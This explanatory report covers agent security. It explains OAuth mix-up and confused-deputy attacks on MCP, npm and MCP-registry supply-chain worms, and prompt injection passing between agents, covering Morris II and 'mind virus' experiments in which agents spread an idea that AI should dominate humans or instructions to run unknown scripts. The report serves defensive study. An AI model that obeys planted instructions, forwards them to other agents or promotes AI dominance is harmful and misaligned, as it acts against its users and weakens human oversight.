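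Google said the worm affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users. Gmail had more than a billion users, so that could still mean about a million people. The worm spread by contagion, but all the tokens came from one authorization server, so Google could stop it for everyone by disabling the application. It did so within about an hour. Google later introduced stricter reviews for applications that request sensitive data, along with warnings about unverified ones.

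The same problem arises in MCP when an unfamiliar client asks for access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorization servers to show the user the name of the site that will receive the authorization code. This would help against an impostor on the web, but it is less useful for an agent on the user's own machine, where the name shown is "localhost" for both the real program and an impostor. For that case, the document recommends, but does not require, that the server display an extra warning.

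### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is a chat agent for company websites, owned by the sales software firm Salesloft. Many companies had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they stored customer records. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to export data from those accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations. The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. The attackers searched the exported records for passwords and access keys that would let them into other systems.

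This was a hub failure because Drift held valid tokens for all of these customers. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the access on 20 August by revoking Drift's tokens.

Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens, which address Hammer's complaint about tokens that work for anyone because they work only for a client that can prove it holds a certain key. These might have stopped the attackers, but Salesloft's investigation found that they had got into Drift's cloud environment, where they might have taken the keys as well. Short-lived access tokens would have helped little because the attackers also had refresh tokens. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage more dependably, since even an attacker with every credential could have exported only what Drift was allowed to read.

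An agent service that stores its users' tokens for mail, files and databases is the same kind of hub, and may hold access to more services per customer than Drift did. MCP requires clients and servers to store tokens securely but only recommends that access tokens be short-lived.

### The mix-up attack

In the mix-up attack, a client sends one company's authorization code to another company. Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz described it in January 2016 in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*. They had built a mathematical model of OAuth to prove it secure, and found four attacks in the process.

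Suppose an assistant can connect to a user's mail service and also to a free weather tool, and an attacker runs the weather tool's authorization server. The user decides to connect the weather tool:

1. The client records that this login is with the attacker's authorization server and sends the browser there.
2. The attacker's server immediately redirects the browser to the mail service's authorization server, using the client ID that the assistant has there.
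3. The user sees a genuine page from the mail service and agrees. If the user has approved the assistant before, the mail service may not ask at all.
4. The mail service sends an authorization code to the client. Nothing in this response identifies who issued the code.
5. The client's record still shows the attacker's server, so the client sends the code there.
6. The attacker uses the code to obtain an access token for the user's mail.

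PKCE does not prevent this. The attacker can copy the fingerprint into the redirect in step 2, and the client then supplies the matching secret along with the code in step 5.

To prevent this attack, the authorization server includes its own identifier, called the issuer, in a response field named `iss`. The client compares this with the issuer it recorded at the start and stops if they differ. In the example, the client would have recorded the attacker's identifier but received the mail service's, so it would not send the code.

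Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett point out in *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* that the issuer field needs no cryptographic protection of its own, because an attacker who could alter the response could already read the code in it and would not need a mix-up attack.

### How long the remedy took

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes OAuth, publishes its finished documents as numbered RFCs. Its working group produced a draft in 2016 that contained the issuer field, but let the draft lapse. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett revived the idea in a separate document, which was still a draft in October 2021.

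| Date | Event | Time since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Fett, Küsters and Schmitz publish the attack and a fix | – |
| March 2022 | RFC 9207 standardises the issuer field | 6 years 2 months |
| January 2025 | RFC 9700 requires a mix-up defence in clients that can use more than one authorization server | 9 years |
| March 2025 | MCP adopts OAuth without mentioning the issuer check | 9 years 2 months |
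| July 2026 | MCP requires clients to check any issuer they receive | 10 years 6 months |

Part of the explanation is that few clients seemed to need the remedy. A client that uses only one authorization server cannot suffer a mix-up, and WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that most consumer clients used only one. The issuer field also helps only if the authorization server sends it and the client checks it, so either side gains little by supporting it alone.

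MCP's own delay is harder to excuse, because RFC 9700 had required a defence against mix-up attacks two months before MCP adopted OAuth. The March 2025 version included an instruction to follow OAuth 2.1's security practices, and developers who traced that reference far enough could have learned about the attacks. But developers who worked only from MCP's text would not have known to add the check.

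*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) formally proposed the rule on 25 March 2026, and the rule became part of the specification four months later. Most of the 16 months between MCP's adoption of OAuth and the new rule therefore passed before the formal proposal.

The protection is still incomplete because clients MUST check an issuer if they receive one, but authorization servers only SHOULD send it. If the mail service in the example leaves it out, a fully updated client will still send the code to the attacker. The client would reject a response with no issuer only if the server it had recorded advertised that it sends one. In a mix-up, that server is the attacker's, which can leave out the advertisement. Lauber chose the weaker wording because many authorization servers do not yet send the field. A later version of MCP is expected to require them to send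 it.

OAuth has another defence, in which the client uses a different return address for each authorization server. Lauber rejected it because MCP's preferred method of registering clients relies on one fixed document that cannot list an address for every server. That method had therefore made this defence impractical before MCP required the other one.

### MCP authorization in five versions

The first version of MCP had no authorization framework. MCP added one in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). Authorization has been optional in every version since then, so the obligations in this table apply only to implementations that support it.

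| MCP version | Main new requirements | Left optional | Weakness addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | All authorization | – |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE | Automatic client registration, token expiry | No common way to log in |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one MCP server, no forwarding of tokens | Automatic client registration, short-lived tokens | Reuse of a token at another service |
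| November 2025 | Clients refuse authorization servers that do not advertise PKCE | New registration method, requests for minimal permissions | Missing PKCE, impractical registration |
| July 2026 | Clients check any issuer they receive and keep credentials separate for each authorization server | Sending the issuer, short-lived tokens | Mix-ups, credentials sent to the wrong server |

In March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted OAuth 2.1, an IETF draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. MCP's main example had the server act as its own authorization server, although the protocol allowed the two to be separate. A developer who copied the example would have had to build a login system as well as a tool.

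In June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) clearly separated the two roles and addressed the more serious problem of servers misusing the tokens they receive. For example, a malicious weather server could try a user's token on a calendar server, which would let the attacker in if it checked only that the token was genuine. The specification now required clients to name the intended MCP server when requesting a token, and servers to reject tokens issued for any other server. It also barred servers from passing the tokens they received to other services, which might wrongly trust the requests.

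These rules also require the authorization server to record the intended recipient in the token. Developers have to apply the rules too, and WorkOS (2026) reports that many still don't. WorkOS gives no count and has a product to sell, but the complaint is plausible, because a calendar server that skips the check still works for honest users and ordinary testing would not reveal the omission.

### Client registration and the shared ID

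The November 2025 changes to registration show how a safeguard can fail when existing software does not support it. An MCP client may encounter a server unknown to its developers, so it needs a way to get a client ID on the spot. Early versions of MCP recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client automatically requests an ID from the authorization server. According to AuthZed, which makes authorization software, only 4% of standard authorization servers supported this.

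Some developers worked around the problem by putting a proxy between MCP clients and the existing authorization server. The proxy registered MCP clients itself, then used its own single client ID for all of them. AuthZed reports that this allowed account takeovers, which researchers demonstrated in responsible disclosures.

The proxy was a confused deputy. Suppose a user has already let it access their files. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and sends the user a link that starts a login. Because the user has already approved the proxy's ID, the file service may skip the consent page. The proxy then passes a code to the attacker's client, which the user never approved. Since June 2025, MCP has required such proxies to obtain the user's consent for each new client.

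The November version of the Model Context Protocol also recommended Client ID Metadata Documents as a replacement for Dynamic Client Registration, which it reduced to an option. With the new method, the client's ID is a web address, and the page at that address lists the client's name and permitted return addresses. An authorization server can read the page without having registered the client beforehand. The July 2026 version deprecates Dynamic Client Registration but keeps it for authorization servers that have not switched.

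### What remains optional

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) guide strongly recommends authorization for servers that handle personal data, but does not require it even for them. Kale cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in April 2026. That figure doesn't show how many required a login or held anything sensitive.

Most of the improvements also do not apply to local servers. Those that use stdio SHOULD NOT follow the OAuth rules and should instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings on the user's machine. These are often long-lived keys that the user has pasted in. The credentials a local server uses for a remote account may therefore never expire and may carry broad permissions unless the user limits them.

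Among remote servers, the rules protect only those whose software has been updated, and many products still use older versions of MCP.

### One client with many authorization servers

OAuth's designers assumed that clients and servers would know one another in advance. As Lodderstedt and colleagues explain, developers built the servers' addresses into the client, and everyone's trust depended on those addresses. An attacker would normally have had to compromise one of those servers to carry out a mix-up attack.

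MCP reverses this arrangement because the user chooses an MCP server, which then directs the client to an authorization server. An attacker can run their own authorization server and only needs to persuade someone to connect a tool that uses it. The Model Context Protocol project accordingly describes mix-up attacks as more common when one client uses many servers.

The risk of a mix-up attack can grow faster than the number of connections. The attack requires one malicious authorization server and one honest one, and a client with k servers has k(k−1) possible such pairings. That is 0 pairings for one server, 2 for two, and 380 for 20. If each server independently has a 1% chance of being malicious, a client with 20 servers has about an 18% chance of including at least one malicious server, compared with 2% for a client with two. Each malicious server could target up to 19 honest ones.

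These figures are upper limits on the opportunities for an attack, not estimates of how many attacks will happen. Several tools may share an authorization server, and a company can restrict its staff to approved tools. An attack also requires the user to start a login with the malicious server. But the calculation shows why a weakness that hardly mattered to a client with one login provider could matter a lot to an agent.

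Researchers are still finding new variants of attacks on OAuth. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, describes an attack on services that manage logins for many tools, including agent services that accept tools from the public. The attacker contributes a malicious tool and uses it to capture a victim's authorization code for a legitimate tool. The attacker then submits that code through their own account on the agent service, and the agent can then act on the victim's mail or files.

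The issuer check can stop this attack only if the service identifies each authorization server by its issuer. Some services let a tool's developer enter the login address and the code-redemption address separately. The developer could then combine the honest service's login address with their own code-redemption address. The draft requires these services to use a separate return address for each combination of tool and provider, and to check that each response arrives at the right one.

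Another attack in the draft targets clients that prove their identity with a digital signature. A malicious authorization server lists the honest server's address as its own, so the client signs a statement addressed to the honest server and sends it to the attacker, who can use it to impersonate the client. The attack requires the client to have the same ID and the same key at both servers. MCP's new registration method, introduced to solve a different problem, gives a client the same ID everywhere. If the client signs with the key in its published document, it will usually have the same key at both servers too. The attack has other conditions, so not every such client is vulnerable.

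### Did MCP gain more protection than weakness?

Because MCP reused OAuth, it could adopt existing fixes. Descope, another vendor of login software, observes that none of the six authorization changes in July 2026 was a new security idea. PKCE and tokens restricted to one recipient also predate MCP. If MCP's designers had invented their own login protocol, it might have had flaws as subtle as the mix-up, which went unpublished for more than three years after OAuth 2.0 was finished, and far fewer researchers would have been looking for them.

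Using OAuth made MCP more complex and brought in some assumptions that suited it poorly. MCP's July 2026 authorization rules draw on ten other specifications, and a developer can make a mistake with any of them. The vulnerability in proxies with a shared client ID arose because MCP combined OAuth with a style of registration that few authorization servers supported. A simpler protocol designed for clients and servers with no prior relationship might have avoided that problem.

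OAuth has probably protected remote MCP servers considerably more than it has weakened them. Most of the flaws MCP inherited from OAuth came with tested remedies, and much of the remaining danger comes from MCP adopting those remedies late or leaving them optional. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has compared MCP with a similar agent protocol that uses a different login system. It would help if researchers used test accounts to measure how many public MCP servers reject tokens issued for other servers, and how many authorization servers send their issuer identifier.

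Even a perfect implementation of OAuth would not solve prompt injection. A token shows that the user authorised the client, but not that the user wanted a particular message sent. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious instructions worked through a legitimate connection, and the IETF's current work on identifying agents would not by itself reveal that an agent had been misled. OAuth can, however, limit the consequences. If the assistant's token allows it only to read messages, the WhatsApp service will reject any request to send one, regardless of the instructions in the fact server's description.

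## Trust in published names: package registries and agent tool registries

OAuth can limit what a tool does with a user's account, but it doesn't show who wrote the tool or whether they are honest. Most people judge that by the tool's name. They give the name to an installer, which fetches the matching software from a registry, a public catalogue of software packages or MCP servers. The largest package registry is npm, which serves the programming language JavaScript and belongs to the code-hosting company GitHub. Many MCP servers are npm packages, so their users depend on the security of both npm and the agent registry that listed the server.

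### What one installation trusts

A weather server usually relies on code from other packages. It may use one package to fetch web pages and another to handle dates, and those packages use others. Installing the server installs them all. The user's trust is therefore transitive, extending to every package in the chain, everyone who can publish a new version of any of them, and the registry that delivers them.

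In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) mapped the dependencies among 676,539 npm packages as of April 2018. They counted how many other packages relied on each one, directly or indirectly, and called that number its reach. A maintainer's reach combines the reach of every package that person can publish.

The average npm package had 2.8 direct dependencies but about 80 in total, from about 40 maintainers. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 maintainers together could reach over half of npm.

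An attacker needs only one of those 40 accounts. If each account had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure), the chance of losing at least one would be about 3.9%. Packages would also tend to be compromised together, because the same few people maintain so many of them.

The paper gives an average reach of about 230, which doesn't match its average number of trusted packages. The two should be equal, because every dependency adds one to some package's reach and one to another package's list of trusted packages. The average of 230 may leave out packages that nothing depends on.

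A package's reach is an upper limit on the harm it can do, since other packages can depend on it without ever running its dangerous code. But npm did little to contain a bad package. Any package could run a script during installation with the user's full permissions, and nothing separated one package's code from another's, much as with NPAPI plugins.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting only about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts. However, checking that maintainers are trustworthy does not prevent their passwords from being stolen.

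### Left-pad, event-stream and dependency confusion

In March 2016 the developer Azer Koçulu removed all his packages from npm after it gave the name of one to a company called Kik. Another of the packages, left-pad, was 11 lines of code that added characters to the start of a piece of text. Projects around the world that relied on it, mostly without their developers knowing, could no longer install. npm restored the package within hours and later restricted removals. This was purely a hub failure, since nobody had attacked anything and the code was sound.

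In 2018, the creator of the event-stream package, who no longer used it, gave publishing rights to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. The stranger added a new dependency with hidden code that tried to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet application, Copay. The package kept its name and still worked for everyone else. About 5,466 packages depended on event-stream, but the attack's reach far exceeded its harm because the theft targeted only Copay. The harm could have been much worse, since Zimmermann and colleagues counted 1,165 other packages with at least as much reach.

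Dependency confusion exploits how installers choose between two packages with the same name. If a company keeps a package called `acme-billing` in a private registry, an outsider can publish another `acme-billing` on npm with a higher version number. An installer that checks both registries and takes the highest version will fetch the outsider's code. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan announced that he had run harmless test code inside more than 35 companies this way, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal. This was a common-mode failure because the companies' installers followed similar rules, even though the companies had no package in common. A company can prevent it by reserving its internal names or by telling the installer which registry to use for each name.

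### Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop

The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared on npm in September 2025, spread by stealing publishing credentials. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, describes the cycle that such worms follow:

1. A developer installs an infected package, and its installation script runs.
2. The script searches the machine for credentials, including any that allow publishing to npm.
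3. The worm uses them to publish infected versions of the packages that the developer maintains.
4. Other developers install those versions, and the cycle repeats.

The worm had infected more than 500 packages by the time GitHub removed them. This was contagion in the strict sense, because each new infection depended on credentials from an earlier victim. Revoking one maintainer's token in time would have protected that maintainer's packages and everyone downstream.

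Suppose 200 maintainers install an infected package before anyone removes it, and the worm finds a usable publishing token on 2% of their machines. It then infects 200 × 0.02 = 4 more maintainers, so R is 4. If only 0.4% of the machines hold such a token, R is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Faster removal lowers R by reducing the number of installs, and better credentials lower it by reducing the share of machines with a usable token.

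IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that the security company Sygnia worked with victims that had published infected packages to customers and also used those packages themselves. When these victims tried to clean up by rebuilding a computer and reinstalling their own software, they could bring the worm back.

A larger successor, ChainDrop, began on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library, and used it to infect other popular packages. The worm then spread to more maintainers through stolen npm and GitHub tokens. Muncaster counts more than 430 packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, reports three times as many, possibly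 because the counts were made at different times or in different ways.

The two billion installs in Muncaster's headline are the normal monthly total for the affected packages, so they do not measure how many people installed an infected version. About 1.7 billion of them come from four packages: keyv, cacheable, flat-cache and file-entry-cache. The attackers got into all four through a single maintainer's account. Zimmermann and colleagues had warned about this kind of concentration seven years earlier.

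### Two-factor login, trusted publishing and provenance

In 2022 npm began to require two-factor login from the maintainers of its most popular packages. This requirement stops a thief who has only a password. It did less against the Shai-Hulud worm, because automated release systems cannot type in a code, so npm had given them tokens that skip the second factor. After the worm, GitHub limited how long publishing tokens last and withdrew an older type that never expired. Trent reports that the 2026 worms still search for npm tokens that can publish without a second factor.

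Trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025, aims to leave attackers no long-lived publishing credential to steal. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which automated workflow may publish a package. For each release, npm checks that the request comes from that workflow and issues a short-lived credential.

A provenance record is a signed public statement of which source code and build process produced a package. It closes a gap that Zimmermann and colleagues had described. npm did not require any link between a package and its public source, so an attacker could publish code that appeared nowhere in the repository.

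ChainDrop got past both trusted publishing and provenance without breaking either. The attackers added malicious files directly to the repository's main branch and made a release, which npm published with valid provenance. The provenance record was accurate because the code had come from that repository. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance the following month. Requiring a second person to approve each change to the main branch would address this better than adding another signature.

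Trusted publishing also had a flaw, which Zorz (2026) describes in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. Some packages were set up to accept releases from a GitHub repository whose name had since become free, so anyone who claimed the name could publish to them. The 1,500 figure counts packages open to takeover, not actual takeovers. In response, GitHub made links between packages and repositories expire after 48 hours unless they have passed validation, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

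Malware scanning has limits too. In September 2026, the security company Aikido detected a Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases. npm's scanning had missed the payload even though researchers had already documented it (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*).

It is hard to say how much these reforms have helped. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) set out GitHub's latest changes on 28 July, a week before ChainDrop. ChainDrop doesn't show that the changes failed, because nobody knows how many attacks they prevented. There is no comparison group like the Windows 7 computers that made it possible to measure the effect of the AutoRun update. The reforms have probably made a stolen npm token less useful to attackers and control of a GitHub repository more useful.

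### Getting a server listed

Agent tool registries are newer than package registries and come in several kinds. The official MCP registry holds short entries that point to a package on npm or elsewhere, or to a remote server's address. Directories such as mcp.so mostly link to GitHub. Smithery also runs servers on its own machines.

OX Security, a critic of MCP's defaults because of its work on launch commands, tested whether registries check submissions and reports that 9 of 11 accepted a malicious trial server. Its *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* says there was no review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the submission, which leaves one of the eleven unexplained. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* repeats the result without a second test. OX has a commercial interest here too, but any registry could easily refute the claim by producing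 its records.

The trial measured only whether servers were accepted for listing. A listed server can't do harm until someone installs it, and a new entry among thousands may attract no users. An attacker would do better to take over an entry that people already trust.

In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) searched for registry entries that an attacker could take over. In June and July 2025 they collected 67,057 servers from six registries: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP, Smithery and npm. The first four, which accounted for 52,539 of the servers, only link to code held elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub.

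They found 1,379 dead links. In 212 cases the GitHub account no longer existed and its name was free, so an attacker could register the name and put a new server at the old address. Another 304 links worked only because GitHub redirected visitors from an owner's former account name to the current one. Anyone who registered the former name could end the redirect and receive those visitors. Together these are about 1% of the linked entries. The npm flaw of October 2026 also came from trusting a GitHub name that someone else could claim, so the two kinds of registry had a similar weakness more than a year apart.

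Some maintainers had published their GitHub tokens in sample configurations. Of 5,659 sample configurations on mcp.so, nine contained a token, and five of the tokens still worked. An attacker could have used one of them to rewrite the owner's server code.

Li and Gao also built a scanner, which flagged 833 servers as having exploitable flaws in their code. They checked 41 by hand and confirmed 37. The scanner flagged suspicious tool descriptions in only 18 servers, and most of those were demonstrations that researchers published to teach people about the attack. Li and Gao did not look for victims, so their figures measure opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks.

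A package name can mislead users even without a takeover. Developers often name a package by adding "mcp" or "mcp-server" to a product's name, and Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in such additions. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers are presumably honest people who connected the same product separately, but users have no easy way to tell which package the product's company wrote.

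### A census of the official registry

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the official registry as of August 2026, obtained source code for 14,353, and searched it with 31 text patterns for eight kinds of weakness. Such searches raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 flagged results by hand, found 56% genuine, and corrected the estimates for each kind of weakness.

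About 11.1% of the scanned servers appeared to have a serious weakness, or roughly 7.6% after correction. Most of these servers were open to the network, for example because a developer had switched authentication off. Flaws that let an attacker insert commands appeared in 1.06% of servers, or 0.18% after correction. Uncorrected scans can therefore overstate how common a flaw is by a factor of about six, and many published figures about MCP are uncorrected.

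The search found no poisoned tool descriptions. Kraishan calculates from this that at most 0.027% of servers contain an obvious one, using all 14,353 scanned servers. But the scanner could only find a match in the 4,238 code repositories from which it recovered tool definitions. The same calculation with 4,238 gives a limit of about 0.09%. Obvious poisoning was still very rare, which fits with Li and Gao's 18 mostly educational cases. Both searches could have missed disguised instructions.

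Users can't tell much about a server from its popularity. Among servers of the same size and age, the odds of a serious finding are about a fifth as high for one with 1,000 GitHub stars as for one with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers have more findings, so overall the number of stars is almost unrelated to the number of weaknesses.

Kraishan was mainly interested in how entries change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, package or address between versions. In 40.6%, the change was "silent", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or the destination changed. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had a rewritten description, and even a corrected spelling mistake would count.

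The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine and does not suggest they were malicious, but the registry gives users no way to tell a routine move from a takeover. A client that saved the old address at installation would keep using it, so the danger is mainly to new users and clients that look up the name again.

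Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. Careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the weaknesses. For someone who cannot inspect the code, frequent unexplained changes are at least an easy-to-spot warning sign.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

A security check of a registry description applies only to the version that was checked. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) measured how long descriptions stay current, using 120 copies of the official registry from an 89-day period ending in July 2026. Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial service that scans these descriptions, and so has an interest in showing that they need rescanning. But most of the figures come from data that Bharti has released, and some are unflattering to the service.

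Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. Three-quarters of entries never changed during the study, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes. Because the same servers change repeatedly, extrapolating from the daily rate of change would give a 30-day figure of 35.8%, three times the actual share of entries that changed.

Bharti's three-quarters and Kraishan's 51.1% can both be right, because Kraishan's percentage excludes servers with a single version. The servers that Kraishan saw change make up 21% of the whole registry, close to the 25% that changed in Bharti's study.

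Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, because few servers had changed before. It would also miss every new server, and new servers change most. Bharti recommends storing a fingerprint of each description and rechecking the description when it no longer matches, which would mean about 39 checks a day. Bharti also recommends regularly sweeping the whole registry. When Bharti compared the service's verdicts with the registry, 4% referred to descriptions that were no longer in it. Half of those verdicts had been out of date from the start because the scanner was reading an old copy.

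These findings concern the summary that people read in the registry, which is at most 100 characters long. The tool descriptions that reach the model come from the server itself, and the official registry does not record them. Neither study could measure how often those descriptions change.

### Smithery and Postmark

In October 2025 the security company GitGuardian disclosed a serious flaw at Smithery. A developer who submitted a server could read files on Smithery's build machine, and one of these contained a credential that controlled more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. An attacker could have run code on those servers and collected the keys that users sent to them. Smithery had fixed the flaw in June, within days of GitGuardian's report, and GitGuardian found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

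The Postmark case was an actual attack. Companies use Postmark to send email, such as invoices and password resets, from their software. In September 2025, somebody unconnected with the company published an npm package called postmark-mcp, based on Postmark's own code. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address belonging to the publisher.

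Koi Security, which discovered the change, estimated that it affected about 300 organisations. The company assumed that a fifth of some 1,500 weekly downloads were in real use, so 300 is a guess and could easily be several times too high. Anyone could read the harmful line in the package, so its existence is not in doubt.

None of the eight kinds of weakness in Kraishan's census covers an email tool that works normally but adds one extra recipient. The census is good evidence that obvious poisoning is rare, but it provides little evidence about how many servers have undisclosed behavior in their code.

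### Approving a server that can change

A reviewer would have been right to approve postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15, but that approval was worthless one version later. Many users would have received the new version automatically because, as Li and Gao point out, people often start MCP servers with a command that fetches the latest release each time it runs. When a server is started this way, approving the package name means approving whatever its owner publishes in future.

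Pinning, signing and re-approval are often recommended together, but they protect against different things.

| Measure | What it establishes | Effect on postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Effect on ChainDrop's releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning a version | The code is the same as before | Keeps existing users on a clean version | Keeps existing users on a clean version |
| Signature or provenance record | Who published the code, or where it was built | None, since the real owner of the name published it | None, since the records were valid |
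| Re-approval when a tool description changes | The text that the model reads is the same as before | None if only the code changed | Not applicable to ordinary libraries |
| Re-approval of each new version | Somebody accepted the update | Helps if the reviewer reads the code | Helps if the reviewer reads the code |

Pinning does best in both cases, but it has two drawbacks. It keeps out fixes as well as attacks until somebody changes the pin. It also may not cover a package's dependencies. A weather server pinned at version 1.0.5 may accept any recent version of the packages it uses, so the next installation can still bring in an infected one. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package in the chain. Some installers can instead wait a few days before accepting any new release, which gives researchers time to find the malicious ones.

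Signing is most useful against impostors. If Postmark had signed its own server and hosts had required that signature, the copy would have failed the check from its first version. Most users could not have known that a genuine signature should exist.

Users cannot pin a remote server's code, because it runs on the operator's machine. Kraishan proposes that registries keep a version history of tool definitions, and that users be asked to consent again when a server moves to a new host. The host application could also tie approval to the exact tool descriptions, which would have caught the fact server in the WhatsApp demonstration. None of these measures would catch a remote email server whose operator adds a hidden recipient, because its address and tool descriptions would not change.

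## Instructions that pass from agent to agent

Pinning and re-approval control which software an agent installs and which tool descriptions it reads. They don't cover the messages that agents send one another while working, because every message is new. Suppose a travel assistant asks another company's agent to compare hotels. The hotel agent reads a page of reviews in which somebody has planted an instruction, and it copies the instruction into its answer. The travel assistant then asks a third agent to book a room and includes the same text in the request, so an instruction planted on one web page has reached three agents.

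Prompt injection can pass from agent to agent when one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. A2A, the standard for messages between agents, cannot easily prevent this, because agents need free text to describe tasks to one another. A2A labels each part of a message as text, raw content, a web address or structured data, but these labels describe only the format, and a planted instruction is valid text. The receiving model doesn't reliably distinguish planted instructions from legitimate text either. The NSA warns of "implicit trust relationships", in which one agent assumes without checking that another's output is valid.

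### Reading, acting and passing it on

An instruction keeps spreading only if the agents that receive it read it, act on it and pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold, where R equals 1, at 1/p meetings per infected agent if a share p of those meetings leads to infection. Above that threshold, the spread tends to grow.

A shared protocol contributes most to the first condition, reading. With custom connections, an agent receives messages only from the few agents its developers connected to it. An A2A agent instead publishes an Agent Card, a short file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in, and other A2A agents know where to look for it. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that a card's descriptions can contain planted instructions, so an agent may read them before it has exchanged any messages.

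Whether the receiver acts on an instruction depends mainly on its model and its existing instructions. The protocol has some influence, because A2A messages are usually requests for work, and an agent that refused all requests from other agents would be useless.

A common format also makes it easier for one agent to hand part of a task to another, because neither has to translate it. But many agents lose their conversation between sessions, so an instruction must be stored elsewhere to spread further. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists saved memory and shared group-chat history as two places where instructions can persist. In a group chat, one message can reach every agent that reads the history, even if no one forwards it.

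### Self-replicating prompts since 2024

A self-replicating prompt is text that leads a model to reproduce it in its output. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested one they called Morris II on email assistants that stored incoming mail and consulted it when drafting new messages. An assistant could copy a poisoned email into a draft, along with private details from the victim's mailbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated results, based on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Over 20 hops from one assistant to the next, the attack succeeded nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

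Later that year, Lee and Tiwari showed that prompts could also copy themselves between agents that exchange messages directly. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) credits them with the first such demonstration and argues that this kind of failure depends on nobody checking messages at the boundary between agents.

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied "mind viruses" in more recent models. These are ideas or goals that lead an agent to spread them through ordinary conversation. The researchers used a language model to improve the messages over several rounds, so their results apply to messages selected for spreading well.

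In one experiment, six coding agents shared a project, and one of them started with an idea to promote. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its final memory file clearly advocated the idea. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily. The spread also depended on the shape of the network, and few agents adopted the idea when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to convince the rest.

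A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents exchanged messages in pairs, then lost the conversation and kept only their files. The researchers tried to spread instructions, such as to run an unknown installation script, and recorded why each attempt succeeded or failed.

| Where the spreading agent kept the message | Share of later infected agents | Infected the next agent | Spreader failed to pass it on | Next agent did not take it up |
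|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed by the researchers in the first agent | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| In a file loaded automatically at start-up | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| In another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

On average, weighted by their shares, the later agents infected about half of the agents they met, so the message could keep spreading if each met just over two others. If all of them had kept the message in another file, each would have needed to meet about six. Agents that had to look for the message often overlooked or ignored it.

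These rates come from susceptible models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If half the agents in a mixed population were immune, p would fall from about 50% to 25%, and each infected agent would have to meet more than four others for the infection to keep spreading. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and an Anthropic model did best, but the researchers have published their code, so others can check the result.

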